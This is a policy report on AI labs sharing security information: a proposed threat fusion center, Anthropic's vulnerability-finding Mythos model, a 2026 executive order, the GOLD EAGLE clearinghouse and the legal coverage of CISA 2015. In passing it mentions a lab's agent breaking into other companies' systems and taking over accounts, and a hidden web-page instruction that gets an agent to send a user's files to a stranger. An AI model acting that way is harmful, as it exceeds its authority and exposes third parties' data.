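A clearance also puts its holder in the awkward position of giving colleagues instructions she can't explain. Suppose a lab's cleared security chief learns that foreign spies can get past a certain login system. She can order the engineers to replace it by Friday, but she can't tell them why, and they may argue that the work should wait until after the next model is finished. If a classified briefing bears on how the lab trains its models, the engineers may be unable to do the work at all without the explanation.

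In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center to deal with these problems. Government analysts and lab staff with security clearances would work on intelligence together, using classified computers and secure meeting rooms. They would also run classified tests of models and receive the labs' reports of suspicious users.

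She expects clearances to remain slow and the number of cleared people to stay small. The centre would therefore have a core of cleared experts and brief others on a single secret when they needed it. Everyone else would get tear-line reports. Labs could lend staff to the centre temporarily, as reservists serve with the armed forces, which would help the government get people whose salaries it can't match.

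Under Hersman's proposal, the labs would share patterns of suspicious behaviour, dangerous prompts and outputs, findings about their models' abilities and signs of foreign targeting, but not trade secrets or logs that identify users. Officials could not use the material to punish the companies. The centre would have no part in foreign intelligence collection or domestic law enforcement. She would model its legal oversight on that of the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together intelligence from many agencies.

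Those limits would be difficult to keep. The centre would depend on analysts from the National Security Agency and the Central Intelligence Agency, and a suspicious prompt reported by a lab could be what their colleagues in intelligence collection want. Anyone who discovered a plot to make a biological weapon would also have to tell the police. Hersman does not settle which agency would host the centre, and the choice would affect how much labs trusted the limits to hold.

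The case for the centre is strongest in biology, where she wants it to start. Labs can discuss hacking with CISA, the IT-ISAC and each other, but they have no comparable network for biological threats. Much of the useful information is also classified. A lab that knew which steps were hardest for real weapons programmes could put its strongest safeguards around those steps.

Starting with CSET's cheaper steps would be a quicker way to address hacking and espionage. Agencies could brief the security chiefs of six companies next month, and those briefings would help show whether labs need a building full of classified computers. Outsiders can't easily judge that need in advance because they don't know how much useful intelligence the agencies are holding back.

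### The record in other industries

The government's attempt at large-scale sharing went badly. In 2016 DHS launched Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that lets companies and agencies exchange threat indicators automatically, with little delay. In 2020 the department's inspector general found that participation and volume had grown, but that few participants contributed indicators and quality had improved little. A 2022 audit found that most of the indicators lacked enough context for anyone to decide what to do.

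The next audit, published in September 2024, had worse findings. Participation had fallen to its lowest level since 2017, and the number of indicators shared had dropped by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022. The auditors attributed the drop partly to one large contributor that had stopped sharing because of security concerns. CISA, which runs the service, also had no proper plan for recruiting and keeping participants.

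The financial sector's ISAC, FS-ISAC, has a better reputation. Banks founded it in 1999, and it reports about 5,000 member firms in more than 70 countries. But membership is a poor measure of success, because a bank can join and read the alerts without ever sending one.

A better test came when Iranian hackers flooded American banks' websites with traffic, in a campaign that grew much heavier from September 2012. US prosecutors later said the attacks hit 46 financial companies over at least 176 days. FS-ISAC raised its threat level to "high" early in the heavier phase, and its members exchanged details of the traffic. Because the hackers moved from one bank to another, banks not yet hit could prepare their defences. The attacks still continued for months, and nobody knows how much worse they would have been without the exchange. Even so, the case is fairly good evidence that sharing helps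 when one attacker goes after many similar companies.

Working relationships can also outlast the formal structure, at least for a while. In March 2025, days after DHS closed the council that let companies and officials meet in confidence, industry groups from different sectors still held their regular intelligence-sharing call, according to Axios' *Cyber council's demise shakes public-private sector trust* (2025). That autumn, about a month after the 2015 sharing law lapsed, Andersen told reporters that sharing with the government was steady, according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025).

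Andersen had a reason to sound reassuring, and a month is a short time. FDD found that some sectors did cut back their engagement after the council closed. The labs may not be as resilient as the other sectors, because they have had much less time to build such relationships with officials.

Some of this experience applies directly to the AI labs. Spies who want model weights will probably try several labs, much as the Iranian hackers tried several banks. Context matters more than volume, so a page explaining how a distillation campaign hid its accounts would help a lab more than a feed of a million addresses. Because there are only six companies, their security staff could simply talk every week.

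A small group also makes it easier to see who isn't contributing. In an ISAC with thousands of members, hardly anyone notices a company that only reads the alerts, but in a group of six, the other five will notice within a few months and can ask why or begin to hold back themselves. Losing a member would also hurt a small group more, since one of the six labs may supply much more than a sixth of the useful information.

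Anonymity works less well among so few companies. A bank that anonymously reports an embarrassing break-in is hard to identify among thousands of others. If the Forum circulates a warning about an intrusion at an unnamed lab that has just finished training an unusually large model, the other members will probably guess which lab it is. They compete for the same customers and engineers, and any of them could use the news to its advantage. Labs therefore have to rely on the agreed limits on how members use shared information, and sometimes on a neutral analyst who reads the full report and passes on only the technical details.

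The labs' reports also need to reach companies outside the group more often than banks' reports do. When a bank reports an intrusion, other banks usually need the warning most. When a lab discovers that its agent has taken over accounts on someone else's website, the website's owner needs the warning first and probably belongs to a different ISAC or to none.

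## Sharing unreleased models and the software flaws they find

Makers of ordinary software often need a lab's warnings, but until recently a lab had little to tell them about their own products. That changed on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic now knew about weaknesses in other companies' programs, including programs that banks, hospitals and power companies rely on, and could use the model to find more.

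A lab whose unreleased model finds software flaws has to decide whom to tell about each flaw and who may use the model. Information about a flaw is dangerous only until everyone has installed the fix. Anyone with access to the model can use it to search other programs for flaws, so access remains dangerous.

### Anthropic's claims and the outside checks

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core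 of the software on most servers, to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

Developers had patched all of these by the announcement. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document describing the flaw. The code reveals nothing about the flaw. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had written the document by April.

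Outsiders had trouble checking the rest. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities, searched CVE, the public register of known flaws, and found 40 entries credited to Anthropic's researchers. Only one of them explicitly credited Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shares the model. According to Anthropic's dashboard, as quoted by the open-source security site Openwall (2026), the company had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects by 22 May and knew of patches for 97, or about 6 percent.

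In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) writes that there is "something fishy" about the data and that Anthropic's refusal to release details is a big problem. He also rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. There is a more ordinary explanation for the low number of patches. An article reposted on longform.social quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the people who maintain open-source programs were short of time, and that some had asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

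Later evidence supports the general claim about AI better than it supports any special status for Mythos. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in October 2026 and credited AI bug hunting for the volume, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Hackaday also reports that OpenAI ran an unreleased model over the Linux kernel that month and, for about $1.2 million, got 948 working attacks that give an ordinary account full control of a computer. If several labs can do this, keeping one model private gives defenders only a short head start.

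### How Anthropic chose who got access

Anthropic chose Glasswing's members itself. It named 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

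The main test was therefore whether an organisation could repair software that many others use. When Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including hospitals that have no part in Glasswing. The test works less well for specialised products. None of the launch partners is a water company or a maker of water-treatment controls, and Anthropic published no scoring or appeals process that such a company could have used.

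On 6 October Anthropic replaced the closed list with three tiers of access that security professionals can apply for, and moved Glasswing's members into one of them. This is fairer to organisations without contacts at the company, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

### The executive order of 2 June

Two months after the Mythos announcement, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a process for models that are very good at hacking. The process works like this:

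1. Officials build a classified benchmark, a set of tests of a model's hacking ability, and choose a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model is above the threshold, even while the model is still in development.
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and others. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
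5. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who use the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure.

The review framework is voluntary, and the label by itself imposes no duty on the developer, although some press reports have called the review compulsory. Trump added that this part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and officials could pressure a lab informally.

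The 30 days are a maximum, so a lab could offer officials only a week. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no waiting period between that date and a public launch. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The access period is counted back from a planned release date, so it doesn't work well for models that a lab keeps for itself. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack, for example, was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI could have asked the NSA to assess such a model even without a release date.

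Classification also makes a mistaken result hard to challenge. Officials will share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a lab might learn that its model is above the threshold without seeing the tests behind that result. Keeping the tests secret does protect them from cheating, and it keeps attackers from learning which skills worry the NSA.

### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI was testing unreleased models well before the order. In August 2024 its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. The agreements also covered joint research on measuring what models can do and reducing their risks.

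Labs mostly give government testers access to their models and receive test results in return. In 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could have combined to take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. CAISI can recommend such fixes or advise a lab to delay a release, but it has no power to stop one.

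CAISI's place in the new process is unclear. The order doesn't name it and gives the decision on covered models to the NSA. The Commerce Department is consulted through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency. A lab could give the same model to CAISI under one agreement and to the NSA under another. The sensible division would be for CAISI to keep testing for a broad range of dangers while the NSA runs the classified hacking tests.

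### GOLD EAGLE

The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, on 14 July, with the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon as the main agencies. The announcement did not name the companies involved, but Anthropic has said it would take part, according to Cybersecurity Dive. WaterISAC, the information-sharing centre for water utilities, is also involved and invites its members to apply to join directly (*White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*, 2026).

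Anyone can submit a report to VINCE, a platform the government runs with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. GOLD EAGLE's software takes in reports of flaws that people found with AI, checks that the flaws are real and removes duplicates. Reports that meet CISA's requirements then become cases in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, and analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center can bring the finder and the software's maker together.

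The order of repair matters because nobody can fix every flaw at once. By October, Microsoft's count of flaws for the year had passed 4,000, while CISA had added only 26 Microsoft flaws to its catalogue of those known to be exploited. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that CISA's Nick Andersen called in August for "ruthless prioritization". But past attacks are now a weaker guide to which flaws to fix first. Attackers once ignored many flaws because exploiting them took too much skilled work, and AI has greatly reduced that work.

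GOLD EAGLE can rank a flaw as urgent but can't make anyone fix it. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as mainly a means of coordination. Participation is voluntary, and the system relies on the 2015 sharing law to protect participants from lawsuits.

Specialists disagree about how useful GOLD EAGLE will be. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, says that companies are already doing the job well and that the government should restaff CISA instead. The Linux Foundation, the security firm Chainguard, and IBM with Red Hat have launched their own vulnerability projects. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, doubts that people will report to GOLD EAGLE first,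 but he thinks the government has an important role in telling users about a flaw and how to respond.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, sees value in removing duplicates and sending each fix to everyone affected. But she warns that the CERT Coordination Center doesn't have the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Her firm sells advice on this kind of process, but her warning fits what open-source maintainers told Anthropic.

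GOLD EAGLE had begun receiving reports by the time it launched. As of mid-November 2026, the administration does not appear to have published how many flaws GOLD EAGLE has handled or how many patches followed. Without those numbers, it is hard to tell whether the program has sped up repairs or only added another place to send reports.

### From a flaw to a patch in a water utility

In a hypothetical case, a lab's model finds a flaw in a program that a water company's staff use to start pumps and open valves from a control room. Anyone who can reach the program over a network can send it commands without a password. The timetable is invented but plausible.

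| Day | What happens | Possible delay | Possible leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model finds the flaw and writes a working attack | The finding waits behind thousands of others | The lab's own records |
| 10 | The lab's staff confirm the flaw and report it through VINCE | Too few analysts to open the case | VINCE's database |
| 20 | Analysts check for duplicates, and the maker confirms the flaw | The maker is small and slow to answer | Anyone the maker brings in to help |
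| 60 | The maker releases a patch, and CISA publishes an advisory | Testing on many kinds of old equipment | The patch, which attackers can compare with the old version |
| 61 | WaterISAC alerts its members | Some utilities don't belong to it | None, because the flaw is public |
| 105 | The lab publishes the technical details | None | None, but attacks become easier |
| 160 | The utility installs the patch | It must wait for a safe time to stop the system | None |

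The first delay can happen before a lab tells anyone outside about a flaw. In a later check, VulnCheck found that Anthropic had reported fewer than 10 percent of its findings to maintainers. In 18 cases, developers had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. Those cases turned out well, but attackers can also find flaws independently, so a lab that keeps a flaw to itself for months risks an attacker finding it before it is fixed.

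Once the report arrives, somebody has to check that the flaw is new and real. Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026) describes how analysts do this for CISA. They search old cases, put the researcher in touch with the maker and ask the maker to confirm the claim. If necessary, a laboratory tests what the flaw can do. The analysts also mediate between a researcher who wants to publish and a maker who wants more time. For the pump program, a laboratory test could show whether a false command only disrupts the screen or starts a pump.

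During this period the details should stay within a small group, under an agreement known as an embargo. Embargoes sometimes fail. In October 2026 someone posted a batch of Linux kernel flaws to a public mailing list instead of the private security list, Hackaday reports, and a flaw known as php2shell leaked a day early. VINCE's database is also an obvious target for attackers, who Moussouris says could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place" instead of breaking into more than a thousand software projects.

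The utility will probably hear about the flaw late. CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon, says that organisations running the software are only "sometimes" included before publication. Under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, CISA tries to disclose the flaw at the same time as the maker and the finder, so that users get clear instructions. A utility whose scanning tools depend on the CVE register might wait longer. American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* reports that AI-found flaws are overwhelming the register and making its data worse.

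The most dangerous period may begin when the patch comes out. Under the convention Anthropic follows, a lab publishes a flaw's details 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. Many organisations take longer than that to install patches. The European Union's cybersecurity agency found that 45 percent of the IT service providers it surveyed took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). A small water utility with one part-time technician could easily be slower than these IT companies.

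Something similar happened to Linux servers in October, after Anthropic reported a flaw in how the kernel handles internet connections. Developers fixed the main versions mid-month, but on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, which package Linux for many businesses, still listed their own versions as vulnerable. By then a researcher had counted about 2.1 million servers that attackers might be able to reach and had seen scans that appeared to be looking for the flaw.

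GOLD EAGLE could save time early on by merging duplicate reports and marking the pump flaw as urgent. It could help even more by getting utilities a temporary defence. The advisory could include instructions for every utility to block outside connections to the control program the same day, which is much quicker than installing a patch. Red Hat offered such firewall rules for the kernel flaw while it worked on its fix. But the agencies can't send an engineer to every small utility or make the maker hurry.

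### Who gets protected first

The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. If every organisation had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking a secret, the chance of a leak would be about 10 percent for a group of 11 and about 40 percent for a group of 51. The 1 percent figure is made up, and careful organisations leak less often than careless ones.

Glasswing limited this risk better than the size of its membership suggests. Members used the model through cloud services, so Anthropic did not have to share the weights. They also searched mainly their own software and open-source code, so Cisco did not need to know about a flaw in an Apple product. A dishonest employee at one member could still misuse the model, but would not automatically get all the flaws the other members had found.

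The choice of recipients also has commercial effects. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and early access gave them a chance to improve those products before excluded rivals could. In 2014, a few companies learned of the Heartbleed flaw before the public did and advertised that they were already protected, while the makers of Linux distributions were unprepared. In an essay described by Hackaday, the security firm Akamai recalls that episode and advises companies to protect their customers before they publish.

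A water utility outside the group can fairly complain that it bears the consequences of a flaw but had no say in who learned about it first. Giving the utility Mythos would not help much, because it usually can't rewrite the software maker's program. It would gain more if the maker had the model and someone told the utility how to protect itself until the patch arrived. The order asks CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Most of them would benefit more from staff to install the patches than from a model that finds further flaws.

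Letting the government choose who gets early access would resolve some of these complaints and raise others. Officials can see which utilities serve a military base or a large city, and they have no product to sell. But the government could be the only outsider with a new model for up to 30 days. The order doesn't require the NSA to report the flaws it finds with a lab's model, and the agency may want to keep some of them secret for its own spying. The order does allow limits on how officials use a model, so a lab that joins should insist on a deadline for officials to tell software makers about the flaws they find.

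Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body of companies and public agencies might eventually be best suited to run this work. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals, which would be clearly better than one company deciding privately, though it would still have to turn some applicants away.

Developers of open-weight models have their own reasons to object. The order assumes that a developer can release a model in stages, first to officials, then to trusted partners and later perhaps to everyone. An open-weight developer can delay publishing the weights but can't take them back. If officials and customers come to expect staged access from responsible companies, open developers could lose business even without a licensing rule. They can also cite Hugging Face, which had to use an open-weight model to investigate the July attack.

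A public release gives attackers and defenders the model on the same day, but defenders usually need longer to act. A utility that takes five months to install a patch gains little from being able to download the model that found the flaw. An open-weight developer could reduce this problem without anyone's permission. Before publishing the weights of a model that is very good at hacking, it could run the model on widely used open-source code, report the worst flaws and give the maintainers time to fix them.

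## What the law protects when companies share

A lab that reports a software flaw or an intruder discloses information that customers, shareholders, rivals or regulators could later use against it. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015 to reduce that risk. The law protects companies that share certain security information under its rules from lawsuits, antitrust claims, public-records requests and some regulatory uses of that information. AI labs get the same protection as any other company, but Congress wrote the law with attacks on computer networks in mind, so it fits some of what labs know much better than the rest. It is due to expire on 11 December 2026.

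### Threat indicators and defensive measures

The law protects two kinds of information, threat indicators and defensive measures. A threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" at least one of the following:

- malicious reconnaissance, which means probing or watching a system to find its weaknesses
- a method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability
- a vulnerability itself
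- a way of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in
- malicious command and control, such as instructions sent to a hacked machine
- the harm an incident caused or could cause, including a description of stolen information
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it

The word "necessary" excludes a lot of information. If an employee receives a fake email, the sender's address and the malicious link are indicators. The employee's name usually isn't, according to guidance that DHS and the Justice Department wrote for companies.

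What the law protects also depends on how it defines a "cybersecurity threat": an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information on it. Congress excluded speech protected by the First Amendment and anything that only violates consumer terms of service.

A defensive measure is anything, such as a firewall rule, applied to a system to detect, prevent or reduce a threat or vulnerability. The definition, as copied on CustomsMobile, excludes any measure that breaks into someone else's system, or that destroys or substantially harms it without consent. A lab can therefore share a rule for blocking stolen accounts, but not a program for breaking into the thief's server.

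### What a company must do first

A company's sharing must be for a cybersecurity purpose, which means protecting a system or its information from a threat or vulnerability. The company must also protect the information it receives from unauthorised access and obey any lawful restriction the sender has placed on that information. A lab that ignored a traffic-light label on a rival's warning could therefore risk its legal protection as well as the rival's trust.

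Before sharing an indicator, a company must use staff or software to check for personal information that isn't directly related to the threat, and remove it. The duty covers only information that the company knows, at the time, to identify a specific person. That is a fairly weak standard for a lab, because chat logs can contain details about people's health, families and jobs that nobody at the lab has read. *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that recent inspector general reviews found no personal information shared in violation of the law. Those reviews looked at an exchange that mostly carried technical indicators, so they are limited evidence about what would happen with chat logs.

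To be protected from lawsuits, a company that sends an indicator to the federal government electronically must also generally use the process run by DHS, now through CISA. There are exceptions for follow-up messages about an indicator already shared and for a company's contacts with its own regulator. A lab that emailed a new indicator only to the FBI or CAISI could still get the protections on public records and trade secrets, but might not get the protection from lawsuits. Congress let the President add a second official process at another department, but not at the Pentagon or the NSA.

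Companies can also share information with each other or through an ISAC, which can forward it to the government. A lab that doesn't want to deal with several agencies could send its warning to an ISAC and CISA and let them distribute it.

### Five protections and their limits

If a company shares an indicator in accordance with the law, a court must promptly dismiss any lawsuit against it for sharing it. Companies get similar protection for monitoring their own networks for cybersecurity purposes. But these protections don't cover the security failure itself. If thieves took customer data because a lab had left a server unprotected, the customers could still sue the lab.

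The antitrust protection lets private companies exchange indicators, defensive measures and help with a threat without breaking federal antitrust law or state laws consistent with it. It does not let them fix prices, divide up a market, take part in boycotts, or exchange prices, customer lists or future competitive plans.

Officials must also withhold shared indicators and defensive measures when someone requests them under the Freedom of Information Act or state public-records laws. Papers from ANCHOR-CI's closed meetings have weaker protection. The withholding rule doesn't stop a court, a journalist or a congressional committee from getting the same facts from another source.

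A company that shares information with the federal government keeps its trade secret protection and its legal privileges, such as the confidentiality of advice from its lawyers. If the company marks an indicator as proprietary, agencies must treat the indicator as proprietary. These protections don't cover what one lab tells another, so labs need a contract like the Frontier Model Forum's agreement to limit how rivals use descriptions of their defences.

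Finally, federal and state regulators may not use information a company has shared to regulate its lawful activities, for example by fining it, but they may use it to help write cybersecurity rules. A regulator can also demand the same facts under its own powers, and a company's voluntary warning does not replace a report that another law requires.

The law lets agencies use the information companies share for more than cybersecurity, including responding to threats of death or serious economic harm, protecting children, and prosecuting hacking, fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) describes the law more narrowly, as limiting agencies to cybersecurity purposes.

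### Why designation makes no difference here

These protections don't depend on sector designation. Congress gave them to private companies generally, and the law's list of definitions doesn't include critical infrastructure. A lab therefore gets the protections whether the President creates an AI sector, adds the labs to the information technology sector or does nothing.

The status matters slightly more under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, which protects information that companies voluntarily give DHS about the security of critical infrastructure. The law shields this information from public-records requests and limits its use in civil lawsuits, though it doesn't stop anyone from suing. Whether the law applies depends on the statutory definition of critical infrastructure rather than the President's list of sectors, but a lab could more easily argue that it meets the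 definition if AI were on the list.

Supporters of designation can still fairly argue that a lead agency would encourage labs to share more, but not that labs need the designation to share threat indicators safely.

### Five things a lab might share

The table's middle column describes the statute, and the last column is an interpretation. Courts have hardly tested these definitions, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the law does not specifically address AI.

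| Item | What the statute covers | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder's network address | Reconnaissance, and command and control | Covered |
| A pattern of distillation queries | Unauthorised efforts to harm a system or its information, but not mere breaches of consumer terms | Doubtful, unless the campaign also used stolen accounts or similar methods |
| A method of defeating a model's safeguards | Methods of defeating a "security control" | Covered if the safeguard protects a system or its data, doubtful if it only blocks harmful answers |
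| A report that a lab's own agent entered another company | Vulnerabilities, methods of attack and harm | Technical facts covered, most of the explanation outside |
| A test result on biological capability | Nothing that fits | Outside |

The company can clearly leave the IP address in, because it is directly related to the threat, even though it may identify a person. The guidance from DHS and the Justice Department gives a similar example, in which traffic from an address seems to be checking whether a web server lacks a recent patch.

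Distillation is much harder to classify as a cybersecurity threat. The statute uses "reconnaissance" to mean a search for security weaknesses, and a distiller's questions, though they can look similar, are meant to copy the model's abilities. The lab could argue that the campaign harms the confidentiality of information on its systems, but this argument is weaker because the lab chose to sell the answers and the weights never left its servers. The exclusion for consumer terms may not apply to a company that bought access under a business contract, but that alone doesn't make a breach of the contract a cybersecurity threat.

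Information about how the distillers got in may qualify for protection even if their questions don't. If they used stolen passwords, the lab can share the affected accounts and the method of theft. Fake identities and networks of proxies also look like methods of defeating a security control, at least if the lab had controls meant to block those users. A cautious lab would focus its warning on the accounts and proxies and ask its lawyers whether it can share the questions. This is awkward for the government, which promised in April to promote wider sharing about distillation.

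Whether the law covers a jailbreak depends on what the safeguard protects. If a hidden instruction on a web page gets a lab's agent to send a customer's private files to a stranger, the method is an indicator because the safeguard protected the files' confidentiality. If the same trick makes a chatbot explain how to grow a dangerous virus, no computer system or data is harmed. The lab could argue that its filter prevents unauthorised use of the model, but that stretches the definition. A jailbreak that produces working malware falls between these cases because the method helps someone attack other systems.

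Lawyers would probably worry most about the report on the lab's own agent. The statute doesn't require a threat to involve a human attacker, so the flaw the agent used, the accounts it took over and the files it copied could all qualify as indicators. The name of OpenAI's server, which Hugging Face found in its investigation, would have been an ordinary indicator. But an account of why staff ignored an alert or resumed a test is rarely necessary to identify the threat.

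The law would protect the lab from liability for sending the warning, but not for the break-in. Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI over the damage, and prosecutors may use shared indicators to investigate hacking. A lab that never intended its agent to break in might have a good defence, but it can't know that before it reports. Unfortunately, this gives the lab a reason not to report when it is at fault, which is when the victim most needs the warning.

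The law covers sharing with federal agencies and with "non-Federal" bodies, including American states and private companies, but it excludes foreign governments. OpenAI's email warning Services Australia about the Medicare portal would therefore have had no protection under this law.

The 2015 sharing law clearly doesn't cover the biological test result. A model's ability to help make a pathogen may be the most important thing a lab knows, but it isn't a threat to an information system. The lab can still share the result with CAISI under a confidentiality agreement, and officials can often withhold confidential business information from public-records requests. Sharing it with rival labs is subject to ordinary antitrust law. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers dangerous abilities of this kind, so part of what its six companies share falls outside the 2015 law. The law does clearly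 cover a vulnerability that a model discovers during a test of its hacking ability.

### Antitrust law and rival labs

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts treat price-fixing between rivals as illegal without considering any benefits. They usually judge an exchange of information by its purpose and likely effects.

Security warnings rarely cause trouble under that test. If one lab tells another which address an intruder used, both still set their own prices and release dates. In their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* (2014), the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They noted that such information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. Later that year, the Justice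 Department told CyberPoint, a security company, that it did not intend to challenge its planned platform for exchanging threat information.

The two agencies' guidance came before the 2015 statute, so sharing warnings was probably lawful already. The statute gives companies more certainty because the guidance only described how the agencies expected to enforce existing law and didn't stop a private company from suing.

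Agreements about models are riskier. Suppose a lab discovers that its new model can break into bank networks, and warns its rivals that theirs may soon do the same. The lab is sharing an indicator if it describes a particular method of attack. But if the labs then agree to delay their next models by three months, they have restricted what customers can buy. The 2015 law wouldn't protect that agreement, and a court might not accept a good safety reason as an excuse for restricting competition. Even telling rivals a planned release date could count as sharing future competitive plans.

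Labs could also get into legal trouble over how they respond to distillation. A lab may name the accounts it suspects of copying its model if the names really are part of an indicator, but it shouldn't give a rival a wider list of its customers. Each lab should then decide for itself whether to serve the suspected accounts, because an agreement among all the labs to refuse could look like a boycott.

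The law is less clear on whether labs can agree to a common safety test before release. Such a test might make models safer without reducing competition much, or it might let the big labs keep out smaller rivals that couldn't afford it. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left companies with less guidance on such questions. Labs that want to coordinate releases would do better to ask for the Justice Department's view in advance, or to seek a new law, than to describe their agreement as threat sharing.

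### The lapses since September 2025

Congress originally set the law to last ten years. It expired on 30 September 2025, just as the federal government shut down, and Congress has since renewed it three times for short periods.

| Date | Event | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | The law lapses | None |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress revives it in the bill that reopens the government | 30 January 2026 |
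| 31 January 2026 | The law lapses again | None |
| 3 February 2026 | President Trump signs a funding act that revives it | 30 September 2026 |
| Early September 2026 | A stopgap funding bill extends it before it can lapse | 11 December 2026 |

The February act changed only the expiry date, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026). Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains that the act applied retroactively from the original expiry. This helped companies that had kept sharing information during the gaps, but they couldn't have counted on it at the time. DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reported that the expiry date was moved to 11 December.

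Reports disagree about how much damage the first lapse did. The Record's *Extension of CISA 2015 info-sharing protections passes* describes it as leaving federal officials unaware of the full scope of threats to critical infrastructure. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) suggests the effect on sharing was limited, which fits CISA's assurance at the time that sharing was steady. Neither article gives figures. The first lapse lasted six weeks and the second only a few days, and many people expected a renewal, so neither lapse shows how companies would behave if the law disappeared for a year.

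The Congressional Research Service warns that without the law's protections, companies may be less willing to share information, and the market for some cybersecurity services could even collapse. A collapse seems unlikely, since the law has already lapsed twice without causing one. Reduced sharing is more plausible, especially at labs whose lawyers haven't been approving these exchanges for long.

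Industry groups have tied the renewal to AI. In a July letter, several told House leaders that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally at risk" if the law expired, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The groups have an interest in keeping their own legal protection, but legal uncertainty would also be bad for a new clearinghouse that asks for thousands of software flaws.

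### Section 1706 of the House defence bill

In July 2026 the House passed its annual defence bill by 216 to 212. Section 1706 would extend the sharing law through 2035 and add definitions of AI and critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). It would also update the government's sharing procedures, require the government to remain able to share indicators in real time, and address the use of AI for cybersecurity.

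Section 1706 contains the WIMWIG Act, which the House Homeland Security Committee approved in 2025. The Republican congressman Garbarino (2025) offered an earlier text of the act for the previous year's defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*. Its wording may differ from that of Section 1706, but it shows how the new definitions could work.

In that version, Garbarino would have added vulnerabilities affecting AI to the definition of a threat indicator, including vulnerabilities in the software or hardware supply chain. He would also have covered methods of "compromising" a security control as well as defeating one. His other changes included:

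- one-time access to classified information for selected people from companies that own or operate critical infrastructure or AI
- explicit permission to use AI for cybersecurity tasks under the law, including removing personal data
- protection against losing copyright, as well as trade secrets, by sharing information with the government

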